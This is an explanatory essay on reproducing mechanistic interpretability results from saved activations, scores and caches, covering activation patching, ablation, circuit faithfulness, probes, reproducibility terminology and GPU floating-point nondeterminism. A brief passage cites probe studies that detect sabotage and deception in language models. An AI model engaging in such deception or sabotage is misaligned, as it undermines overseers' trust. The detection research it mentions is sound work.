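# Can interpretability findings be trusted when they are reproduced from saved intermediate results?

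## What a circuit or ablation result is computed from

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They describe its aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling a model's behaviour, and point to recent calls for claims that other researchers can test and reproduce.

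In a typical study, researchers run a language model on a set of prompts, record numbers from the middle of the computation, and use them to argue that certain parts of the model produce a certain behaviour. Generating those numbers can take a lot of computing time, so researchers often save them. Someone checking the finding later can download the files and redo the final steps without running the model. The usefulness of that check depends on what the files contain and which steps it leaves out.

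### The model and the task

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words numbered in a fixed vocabulary. At every token position the model holds a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per position. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The model assigns a higher probability to next tokens with higher logits. An activation is any vector the model computes at a given layer and position, such as the output of a single head.

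*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The main metric was the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. These baseline figures depend on the prompts and how they are scored. Later studies, with their own prompts and scoring, report lower success rates for the same model: 92% in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

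Most experiments on this task also need a corrupted prompt, which is nearly identical to the clean one but has a different correct answer. "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" differs in one token, and its correct answer is "John". The researcher still measures the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", so the metric is negative on the corrupted prompt. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and editing activations, does this with eight prompts. The average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones. These averages are opposites because the corrupted set contains the same eight sentences with each pair swapped. Individual clean prompts range from 1.72 to 5.77.

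The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the repeated name, as above, finds components that track which name is the indirect object and where it appears. It misses the components that work out that a name should come next, because both prompts call for a name. Wang and colleagues instead put three unrelated names into the sentence, which also removes the repetition.

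### Activation patching and its score

Activation patching means replacing one activation with its value from another input and measuring how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of such techniques for non-experts, breaks the experiment down into two prompts and three runs. For the example they are:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the output of one component, say head 9 in layer 9.
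2. Run the model on the clean prompt and note the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved value. The later layers compute onwards from the altered value. Note the new logit difference.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of a component e as

S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

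Here x is the clean prompt and x_corr is the corrupted one. M_e(x) and M_e(x_corr) are the values that component e takes on those two prompts. Y(x, m) is the output metric, here the logit difference, when the input is x and the component is set to m. The last term is the metric on the ordinary clean run, because setting a component to the value it already has changes nothing. If the clean logit difference is 3.5 and overwriting one head lowers it to 2.0, that head's score is −1.5.

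Heads that favour the right name therefore get negative scores, and heads that work against it get positive ones. GPT-2 small has both kinds. Wang and colleagues used a narrower variant, path patching, which lets the change reach the logits directly but not through other heads. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

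Many studies patch in the opposite direction, from the clean prompt into the corrupted one, to find which activation restores the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not equivalent. If a later component needs the right signal from two activations, A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so corrupting finds both, but restoring A alone has no effect while B is still wrong. If the right signal from either A or B is enough, restoring either one works, but corrupting only one has no visible effect. The TransformerLens notebook patches from clean to corrupted and rescales the result so that 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery of the clean logit difference. A saved table of scores is hard to interpret without a record of the patching direction and the scale.

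Patching one place at a time also cannot detect some interactions between components, no matter how accurate the measurements are. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyzes these interactions mathematically.

### Ablation, circuits and faithfulness

Ablation measures the effect of removing a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Patching ablation replaces it with its value from a corrupted prompt, which is the operation in S(e).

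These give different results. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, later parts of the model may rely on the usual average, and the results were noisy in practice. They instead used mean ablation, with averages taken from the prompts with three unrelated names. They computed these averages separately for each template so that the same position always had the same grammatical role. Averages over the original task prompts would have kept information that helps with the task, such as the fact that a name repeats. Their ablation numbers therefore depend on a second set of prompts that the final figure doesn't show.

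An ablation can also understate what a component does. When Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to score every component and keep those whose score passes a threshold. Researchers first average each score over many prompt pairs, because they want a circuit for the task rather than for one sentence. They also choose the threshold and how to treat the sign of a score. For example, heads 10.7 and 11.10 are included if the rule keeps every large effect, but dropped if it keeps only helpful components. Mueller and colleagues regard both aims as legitimate but say they call for different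 metrics. Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand, tracing back from the logits step by step, and ended with 26 heads.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit performs when the researcher ablates everything outside it. The 26-head circuit reached a logit difference of 3.10 against 3.56 for the whole model, or 87%. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio with a floor:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

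In this formula, m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated network, and 1 means that it matches the full model. The two definitions can give different values for the same circuit. If the fully ablated network had a logit difference of 1, the figures of 3.10 and 3.56 would give f = 0.82 instead of 0.87. A circuit can also be highly faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without the stand-in heads and the heads that oppose the right answer, and it came within 0.1 of the full model. But it did worse than their 26-head circuit when they removed parts from both the circuit and the model.

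### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off a model's activations. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe is trained separately from the model. Once the model has produced the activations, training the probe requires only those activations and a label for each example. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to detect sabotage and deception. Its simplest probe multiplies the activation by a vector of learned weights, divides by a fixed scale (an average activation size over 512 training examples) and adds a constant. A saved probe of this kind is at most a few thousand numbers per layer, but those numbers are meaningful only for activations from the layer and model the probe was trained on.

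A successful probe shows that the probed information is present in the activations. Belinkov points out that this doesn't show whether the model uses the information, which patching and ablation test.

### From prompts to figure

Put together, a circuit study is a chain in which each file comes from the one before it. For the example task the chain looks like this:

| File | What it holds | Does making it require the model? |
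|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Clean and corrupted sentences, with the right and wrong name for each | No |
| Tokens | 15 integers per prompt, including a start marker | Only its vocabulary |
| Activations | For both versions of each prompt, 15 × 768 numbers at each point in the residual stream, plus the outputs of heads and MLPs | Yes |
| Scores | One number per component and prompt pair, then the averages | Yes, one patched run for each |
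| Circuit | The components that pass the threshold | No |
| Ablation test | The logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated | Yes |
| Figure | A plot, or a headline such as "87%" | No |

Once the activations are saved, a probe study can train its classifier without the model, but a circuit study has to run the model again. A component's exact score depends on what the later layers do with the altered value, and activations saved from ordinary runs don't include that.

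One reason to save intermediate results is that patching takes many runs of the model. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that every patch takes a separate run. The TransformerLens notebook patches 12 layers at 15 positions, which makes 180 runs over its eight prompts, and exact scores for every connection between components take far more. Fast approximations exist, but they are less accurate. Storing the results takes little space, since a table of scores for all 144 heads is less than a kilobyte.

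The tradeoff between storage size and the cost of regeneration is less simple for activations. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports 2 bytes per token for text and about 8,000 for the matching activations, and its researchers generated activations as needed instead of saving them in advance. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (more than 20 million gigabytes) to train sparse autoencoders, secondary networks that break activations down into simpler features. They estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again.

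*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) finds that training can replay a smaller store of activations several times, which cuts storage by a factor of 8 to 64. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, compressed the activations for one training run from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by rounding each number to 8 bits. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%, so a file compressed this way only approximates what the model computed.

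The remaining reason for using saved results is lack of access to the model. Lieberum and colleagues observe that work on proprietary models is harder for others to build on, and when a company keeps its model private, saved results may be all that an outsider can get. Some researchers substitute another model. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes for deception on transcripts from Google's Gemini, but it takes the activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processes the transcripts. The probe for falsification detects 56.8% of the positive cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%. This is evidence of a signal in GLM's activations, but it does not show what Gemini computed when it wrote the text.

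TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes the function `run_with_cache`, which runs the model once and returns the logits and a dictionary of activations. Each activation has a name, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` for the residual stream after block 5. The dictionary's reference page, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, lists the residual stream at several points in each layer, the internal vectors of every head, the pattern of which positions attend to which, the MLP values, and the scale factors the model uses to normalise its vectors. A user can keep only some of these to save memory. The cache also holds a link to the model, and some of its functions need the weights. In the notebook, for instance, the first run had not stored each head's separate contribution to the residual stream, so the library computed it afterwards. Someone who receives only the arrays cannot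 do that, and also has to find out what each name meant under the library version and settings that produced the arrays.

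## Reproducing from saved files and regenerating from the model

Someone who wants to check a published finding can start from any file between the prompts and the final figure. The check tests the steps after that file and assumes the earlier steps were done correctly. Researchers call almost any such check a reproduction, so two people can both report reproducing a result when one ran the model and the other only redrew a plot.

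### Five ways to repeat a study

Consider an invented probe study on the indirect object task. A researcher runs GPT-2 small on 5,000 prompts like the one about Mary and John, which ends in "gave a drink to", and saves the residual stream at the last token after each layer. They train one probe per layer to read off whether the correct answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. They then test the probes on 1,000 prompts that they kept out of training, save a table of right and wrong answers, and plot accuracy by layer. A second researcher can repeat this study in five ways:

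- *Recomputing the figure from saved results.* They start from the table of right and wrong answers, work out the accuracies and redraw the plot.
- *Rerunning the analysis on saved activations.* They train the probes again on the saved vectors, perhaps with other training settings.
- *Regenerating the activations.* They run the stated model on the same prompts, compare the new vectors with the saved ones, and repeat the analysis on the new ones.
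- *Resampling the prompts.* They draw 5,000 new prompts and do everything again.
- *Reimplementing the code.* They write new code from the published description. They can do this for the whole chain or for a single step.

Recomputing the figure and rerunning the analysis are both cached reproductions, since neither runs the model.

Some papers now automate the least demanding of these checks. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) used patching, ablation and probes to study how a small decision model chooses between options. Their build scripts recompute every number in the paper from cached result files. The files hold a value for each test item, not just averages, so readers can also recompute the confidence intervals. Readers of *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026), a study of models that locate objects in images, can regenerate the figures and the main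 results table without a model or a graphics processor (GPU), but they need to train models and have the image data to repeat the experiments.

Schröder (2026), in *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, distinguishes four levels of reproduction for a study that trains small language models on tasks a program can check. At level 1, a script regenerates every table, figure and statistic from saved evidence files each time the paper is built, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Schröder writes that this "checks the analysis, not the measurements". Level 2 re-evaluates the trained models, level 3 retrains them on the recorded data, and level 4 starts over from public materials and produces new tasks, so its results are a new sample. Schröder ran level 1 in full, four training steps of level 3, and a small trial of level 4.

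### How the standard terms apply

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question but each collect their own data. Regenerating the activations fits the definition of reproducibility, and resampling the prompts comes closest to replicability. Whether a cached reproduction fits the definition of reproducibility depends on what counts as the input data. The definition allows this to mean the activations, which are the input for someone training a probe, or the prompts, which are the input for the study as a whole.

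ACM, a professional society for computing, awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Under the definitions in ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), an independent group has reproduced a computational result if it gets the same result using the authors' own artifacts, and replicated it if it uses artifacts it developed completely independently. Saved scores are artifacts, so by this definition a group that redraws a plot from them has reproduced the result, just like a group that runs the model again. ACM counts reimplementing the code as replication, whereas the National Academies' definition of replication depends on new data. ACM calls it repeatability when researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. A paper that recomputes its own figures shows repeatability for the last steps of the chain.

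Older papers can use "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round, because ACM swapped its definitions of the two words in 2020. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces the conflict to two traditions. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same data, while ACM's earlier definitions followed the experimental sciences, where reproducibility involves different laboratories and equipment. Plesser found a paper on terminology that described a group as having "reproduced" a result with new code, against the paper's own definition. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* also notes different and sometimes contradictory definitions, with many authors treating the two words as synonyms. Naming the file a check started from is therefore more informative than calling the check a reproduction.

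### Five conditions

Suppose the second researcher recomputes the figure and gets the published accuracies exactly. To conclude that GPT-2 small really carries this information at those layers, they have to assume five things:

1. The file came from the stated model, inputs and code.
2. Regenerating the file would give nearly the same numbers.
3. The finding does not hinge on differences that small.
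4. Today's code reads the file in the way the code that wrote it intended.
5. The result does not depend on the particular prompts and settings.

A file can fail the condition on origin without anyone noticing for a long time. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) used a public dataset with a column that was supposed to hold answers from the language model Llama 3 8B. All 150,000 records held the same placeholder sentence in that column, which reading a few rows would have revealed. Anyone who recomputed the published figures from the original result files would still have got a perfect match. With corrected data, one method performed better than first reported, while another went from "close to ineffective" to worse than doing nothing at most settings.

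The next two conditions, on closeness and on margin, belong together. The National Academies expect an exact match from a repeated computation in many cases but accept a range of variation in others. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of software that detects machine-written Russian text, compared 2,750 scores from a refitted model with the saved ones. The largest discrepancy was 0.0000005, half a unit in the last saved digit, so the match was about as close as the saved file could show. Schröder tested the same trained model twice, and it passed 25 of 400 attempts the first time and 30 the second, because it samples its answers at random. A difference between two runs therefore doesn't always indicate a fault.

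*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a case closer to activation work. The researchers had to split one model across several devices, and they compared the resulting features with reference features from a single device. The relative difference averaged about 0.5% and reached 2.6% at most. A difference of that size matters when a score is close to a cutoff. If a circuit includes every head with a score above 0.10, a 2.6% change could remove a head with a score of 0.101 but not one with a score of 0.50. The paper also describes a defect that changed the numbers only modestly but reversed the paper's central conclusion.

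Code can misread a saved file without producing an error message. For GPT-2 small, a table of head scores has 12 rows, one for each layer, and 12 columns, one for each head. Because the table is square, code that treats the rows as heads and the columns as layers will load it normally and plot the score of head 9.6 as that of head 6.9. An error of this kind affected *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that plan experiments. A prediction model and part of the baseline method had been trained with the input fields in one order, but in the actual experiment the fields arrived in alphabetical order. Validation had covered only the offline code, where the order was right. After the correction, the baseline became stronger, all three differences in one of the main comparisons became statistically significant, and one language model's improvement stopped being significant.

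Even an exact regeneration does not test the last condition, because it uses the same prompts and settings as the original. Khan and colleagues measured how often a model follows an option's name when the name contradicts its description. For their main fine-tuned model, the rate was 58.8% over 951 questions, but it ranged from 41.9% on questions about company departments to 93.7% on questions about sentiment. Three more copies, trained in the same way with different random seeds, had overall rates of 47.8% to 55.8%. Rerunning the original model on the same 951 questions should give about 58.8% again, regardless of how much that figure depends on the mix of questions and the training seed.

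None of the five conditions covers whether the code calculates what the paper describes. The National Academies warn that rerunning code with an undetected error can produce the same wrong result. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) retested saved probes with current software. The results for five of seven models came within 2 percentage points of the published ones, and the other two did so after retraining. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that the paper's empirical results are not supported because of errors in the evaluation code.

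### Which repetition finds which fault

The invented probe study can be used to compare what each repetition finds. Suppose it contains exactly one of these faults:

- *Wrong model revision.* The researcher's script loaded a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 small instead of the original release.
- *Off-by-one position.* The code saved the activation at "drink" instead of at the final "to".
- *Leftover activations.* After saving the activations, the researcher swapped the two names at the start of some prompts. This changed the labels, but the script kept using the old activations.
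- *Plotting bug.* The plotting script shows every accuracy one layer too early.
- *Unlucky sample.* By chance, the test prompts are easier than usual.

The first four repetitions in the table use the original code. Regenerating and resampling use the stated model. The reimplementation covers the whole chain, using the stated model and the original prompts.

| Fault | Recompute the figure | Rerun the analysis | Regenerate the activations | Resample the prompts | Reimplement the code |
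|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model revision | No | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Off-by-one position | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Leftover activations | No | No | Yes, if the script ignores the old file | Perhaps | Yes |
| Plotting bug | With a new plot | With a new plot | With a new plot | With a new plot | Yes |
| Unlucky sample | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Regenerating the activations exposes the wrong revision because the new activations differ from the saved ones by far more than rounding error. This only works if the checker loads the stated release. A script that requests a model by name alone may fetch the same wrong copy again. Resampling the prompts may also change the accuracy, but then the checker cannot tell whether the model or the new prompts caused the change. A new sample is easier to interpret after the checker has regenerated the activations for the original one.

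The position error is harder to find. The final "to" is at position 14, counting from zero and including the start marker. Code that doesn't count the marker treats position 13 as the last token and saves the activation at "drink". The saved vector has the right length and ordinary values, and running the original code on other prompts repeats the mistake. A second programmer who writes new code from the paper's phrase "last token" will probably get the position right, but could also forget the marker.

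Researchers can test the measuring code before they save anything. Khan and colleagues compared their modified model with the standard version on 48 items and found that the output scores differed by at most 0.00006. They also patched a layer with its own activations and confirmed that nothing changed. Those tests rule out many errors, but they can't detect patching at the wrong position, because overwriting an activation with itself has no effect at any position.

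Rerunning the original script with the plotting bug gives the same wrong plot. A checker who makes a new plot from the saved results, or reads the accuracies off the table, will notice the shift. Cached reproductions are good at finding errors that arise between the saved results and the published page, such as a miscopied number, a wrong average or a figure left over from an earlier draft. They are stronger when the checker replaces a step with independent code. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a system that finds the papers and pages that answer a research question, and recomputes the system's scores with the competition organisers' evaluation program instead of the project's own.

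Researchers can also use the saved results to estimate how far off a score might be because of an unlucky sample. If a probe is right on 80% of 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 77.5% to 82.5%. That interval accounts only for chance variation among prompts of the same kind, and drawing new prompts from the same templates doesn't remove this limit. Checking whether the result holds for sentences with another structure requires writing those sentences and running the model on them.

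### Stale caches

The leftover activations in the example are a stale cache. A program that caches its results stores each one under a key, a label built from some of the settings. Before repeating a slow step, the program looks for a result under the same key and reuses it if there is one. The cache becomes stale when something that affects the output changes but isn't part of the key. If the key in the probe study consists of the model's name, the layer and the token position, editing the prompts leaves the key unchanged, and the program loads the old activations. A researcher can then believe they have regenerated the activations when the program never ran the model.

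The project behind *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cached grammatical analyses and embeddings (vectors that represent a text) under each document's identifier alone. When the researchers corrected their data, the text of 68 documents changed but the identifiers did not, so the cache would have returned results for the old texts. They added a hash of the input text (a short fingerprint that changes when the text does), a cache version and the model revision to the cache key.

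They left the version of the preprocessing code out of the key. Including it would have forced them to recompute 1,814 documents without changing the results, because identical input text gives an identical analysis. They confirmed that the text was identical for all 1,916 documents. Unnecessary information in a key wastes computing time, but omitting necessary information can produce wrong results without an error. Workflow engines, which are programs that run multi-step analyses, involve the same choice in their rules for reusing results.

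The opposite problem occurs when a script recomputes something it should have loaded from a file. Chauhan measured how often the system showed the correct page to the language model that reads the papers, and found an average of 52.6% over 97 question-paper pairs. A pair counted only if an earlier stage of the system had found the paper. After Chauhan changed that stage, the same script returned 53.3% over 90 pairs, with no warning that the set of pairs had changed. Chauhan fixed this by tying the script to the earlier stage's saved output, and concludes that "a reproducibility claim should name the artifact, not only the script."

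### When the saved file is the only record

Chauhan's system calls a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, through an interface that doesn't allow control of the random seed, so running the system again would give different answers. Chauhan released the model's saved responses, each stored under a hash of its prompt. A program replays the whole system from these responses and checks that none is missing and that the output matches the original byte for byte. This tests all the code around the model, but it does not show how the model would respond to the same prompts today.

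For *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) made 720 calls to the model GLM-5.2 and released cleaned summaries of the results without the original prompts and responses. Rahman calls this "analysis-level reproducibility" and notes that a future run may differ if the provider changes the model. Readers can recompute the statistics but cannot check whether the responses were scored correctly.

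Outside services other than models can change too. *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse* (2026) tests a way for AI agents to share computation, and in its experiments one agent added text from the live Wikipedia site to every prompt. In the original run, the method lost 12, 4, 9 and 6 questions out of 153 for teams of two, three, four and five agents. In a later run, it lost 7, 3, 4 and 11. With the Wikipedia step turned off, two runs of the baseline gave the same result on all 153 questions. The researchers now report results without that step, but this is a different setup. If they had saved the Wikipedia text, they could have repeated the original experiment.

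Even for open models, outsiders may lack the exact weights. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain data, trained models with five random seeds but published the weights for only one. For the other four, readers can recompute the statistics from the released results or train new models. Training takes 10 to 11 hours per model on one GPU, plus a few hours to prepare the text, and models trained on different hardware will not be identical to the originals.

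For these reasons, the National Academies recommend that researchers share intermediate results for steps that nobody can repeat exactly. Files that turned out to be wrong can also be worth keeping. The *Unimodal Shortcuts* researchers kept the tables from before they fixed their defect, so they could compare both versions and see that the fix had reversed their conclusion. Without the old tables, they write, the revision would have looked like a change of mind.

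Failing to save data or models can also limit later work. In the later rounds of training, Schröder's system recorded how many attempts succeeded but not which task each attempt belonged to, and it did not keep the trained models. Readers can still recompute the published totals, but nobody can run the statistical tests Schröder planned on those rounds, because the tests compare results task by task.

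## Why the same model gives different activations on different runs

The second condition for relying on a saved file is that running the model again would give nearly the same numbers. On a fixed prompt, a language model's forward pass (the computation from tokens to logits) involves no random choices, but two researchers who run the same weights on the same prompts often get slightly different activations. Computers round after almost every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware, the software and how much work the machine does at once.

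### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store activations as floating-point numbers, which combine a power of two with a fixed number of fraction bits. The common format bf16 has 7 fraction bits, so it has 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. Between 256 and 512 these values lie 2 apart, so bf16 can hold 256 and 258 but not 257. Suppose a program adds 256, 1 and 1 and rounds to bf16 after each step:

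- (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256. The first sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding the other 1 does the same again.
- 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258, because 1 + 1 is exactly 2 and bf16 can hold 258.

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so the way numbers are grouped can change the total. Near 258, values are 0.25 apart in fp16, which has 10 fraction bits, and about 0.00003 apart in fp32, which has 23. Both formats therefore give 258 with either grouping, but they still round results that fall between the values they can represent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He on the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

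Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which involves long sums. When GPT-2 small multiplies a residual stream vector by a weight matrix, each number in the result is a sum of 768 products. A GPU can add them in one chain, or two of its cores can add 384 each and then add the two subtotals. Both methods are correct, but their results can differ because of rounding.

GPUs usually keep the running total in fp32 and round only the final result to bf16 (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). This rounding hides most of the differences, but those that remain are a full bf16 step. If adding in one order gives 256.99997 and adding in another gives 257.00003, the stored results are 256 and 258, and the next layer receives different inputs.

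### What changes the order

Random seeds don't affect the order of addition. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, separates the seed from the numerical causes. A seed fixes the random draws that select the next token when a model samples its output. It matters if a researcher records activations while the model writes its own text, because a different seed can produce different text. Running the model on a fixed prompt involves no random draws, so the seed doesn't change the activations.

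Some differences come from nondeterministic kernels. A kernel is a program that a GPU runs for one operation, such as a matrix product. In some kernels, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic addition), so the order of addition depends on which cores finish first. Cankaya tested models from several developers and found nondeterminism only in certain kernels for models with weights compressed to integers. Otherwise, repeated runs matched to the last bit when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs stayed the same. Two A100 cards from different cloud providers also gave identical results.

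Results can sometimes differ even when the same prompt is run twice in the same configuration. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single prompt through Qwen3-8B on an NVIDIA H100, with no other prompts in the batch. With the default attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, one of their setups produced two different texts in four runs. In one case a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5, one bf16 step at that size, and this reversed the order of the two leading tokens. The results were identical after they switched that kernel off. A researcher can catch this variation by running the same prompts twice in the same configuration before comparing anything else.

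The type of GPU can affect activations because the circuits that multiply matrices, called tensor cores, add products in groups, and the grouping differs between GPU generations. The A100, for example, adds eight bf16 products to the running total at a time. Software libraries also choose different kernels for different GPUs, and a library update can change the choice.

The effect of using several GPUs depends on how they divide the model. If each GPU holds complete layers, it only passes its results to the next one, and Cankaya got the same bits with one, two and four A100s. If the GPUs share each layer, they have to combine partial sums, which changes the order of the additions.

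In Cankaya's rough ranking of the causes, number format has the largest effect, followed by the attention kernel and then the GPU model. Batch size and the sharing of layers between GPUs rank lower.

Some differences that appear to come from hardware are caused by different input tokens. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their experiments ran past midnight, the model received different tokens, and for up to 37.6% of prompts, answers that would otherwise have matched differed between GPUs. Comparing the saved tokens with the new ones shows whether this has happened.

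### Why the batch matters

A batch is the set of prompts that a GPU processes together. In He's post, Thinking Machines multiplies the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times and gets the same result every time. It then multiplies one row by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The other rows should not affect the first, but the two results differ by up to 1,669, in sums whose running totals can reach about a billion.

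The batch size can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers, because it affects how the kernel divides the work. With many rows, there are enough separate sums to keep all the cores busy, and each core can add a whole sum by itself. With only a few rows, most cores would be idle, so the library may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. The library bases this decision on the shapes of the matrices, so the order is the same every time for a given batch size. Most standard kernels lack batch invariance, the property that an input's result does not depend on what else the GPU processes with it.

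The content of the other prompts in the batch makes no difference. Cankaya changed the tokens in the neighbouring prompts and never saw an effect on the first one. But Qi and colleagues explain that the lengths of the other prompts can matter, because software often pads every prompt to the length of the longest in the batch.

People who use a model through an online service can't control the batch size, because it depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

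Researchers who save activations on their own machines choose the batch size, but it can still vary without their noticing. Splitting the invented probe study's 5,000 prompts into batches of 64 leaves only 8 prompts in the last batch. A second researcher with less GPU memory might use batches of 16.

Attention sums over all the earlier tokens, and the kernel may split that sum differently when the model processes a whole text at once than when it generates the text token by token. Activations recorded while a model generates an answer therefore may not match those recorded when the finished answer is fed back in.

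A quick test can also miss the problem. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the output of a small Qwen model for texts processed alone and in batches. With texts of 512 tokens, batches of 8, 16 and 32 changed nothing. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed about 54% of the measurements, while a batch of 32 changed none. Cankaya likewise found that batch size stopped mattering for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The example prompts about Mary and John have 15 tokens, so neither result is much evidence about them.

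### How far the results move

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how GPU setup and batch size affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, using two or four GPUs, either L40S or A100, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

The largest spread came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. In bf16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points, and the standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged 9,189 tokens. With fp16 these figures fell to 5.74 points and 5,990 tokens, and with fp32 both were zero.

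The accuracy figure is large partly because the test has so few problems that each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in bf16 and 0.12 in fp32. Even in fp32, 30% of the other reasoning model's answers to the hardest set of coding problems differed between configurations, though they first differed after about 3,800 tokens on average instead of 32.

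These differences grow because each token the model generates becomes part of its input. In one bf16 example, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the two runs produced different texts from that point on.

When activations are saved on a fixed prompt, both runs process the same tokens, so rounding differences can pass from layer to layer but can't change the input. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of probes, also distinguishes between prompts and generated text. Changing the batch size in bf16 left the two runs on different tokens in 25% of cases by the twentieth generated token. On the prompts themselves, Llama and Qwen activations in fp32 were identical across batch sizes. The spread in benchmark scores is therefore a poor guide to how much a regenerated activation file will differ from the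 original.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty come closer to measuring the rounding itself. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on fixed texts, once alone and once in batches of 32, and recorded the gap between the two highest logits at 32,640 positions. When they ran the texts alone a second time, the token with the highest logit never changed, so the changes described below come from batching.

| Format | Fraction bits | Smallest change in the gap | Standard deviation of the changes | Positions where the leading token changed |
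|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 320 |
| fp16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 0.011 | 45 |
| fp32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0 |

Each fraction bit halves the spacing between neighbouring values. bf16 has three fewer fraction bits than fp16, so its steps are 2³ = 8 times larger. The smallest change was larger by exactly this factor. The standard deviation also differed by a factor of about 8, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* found roughly the same factor for activations. About half of the gaps in bf16 and fp16 didn't change, because the underlying error was smaller than one step and rounding removed it.

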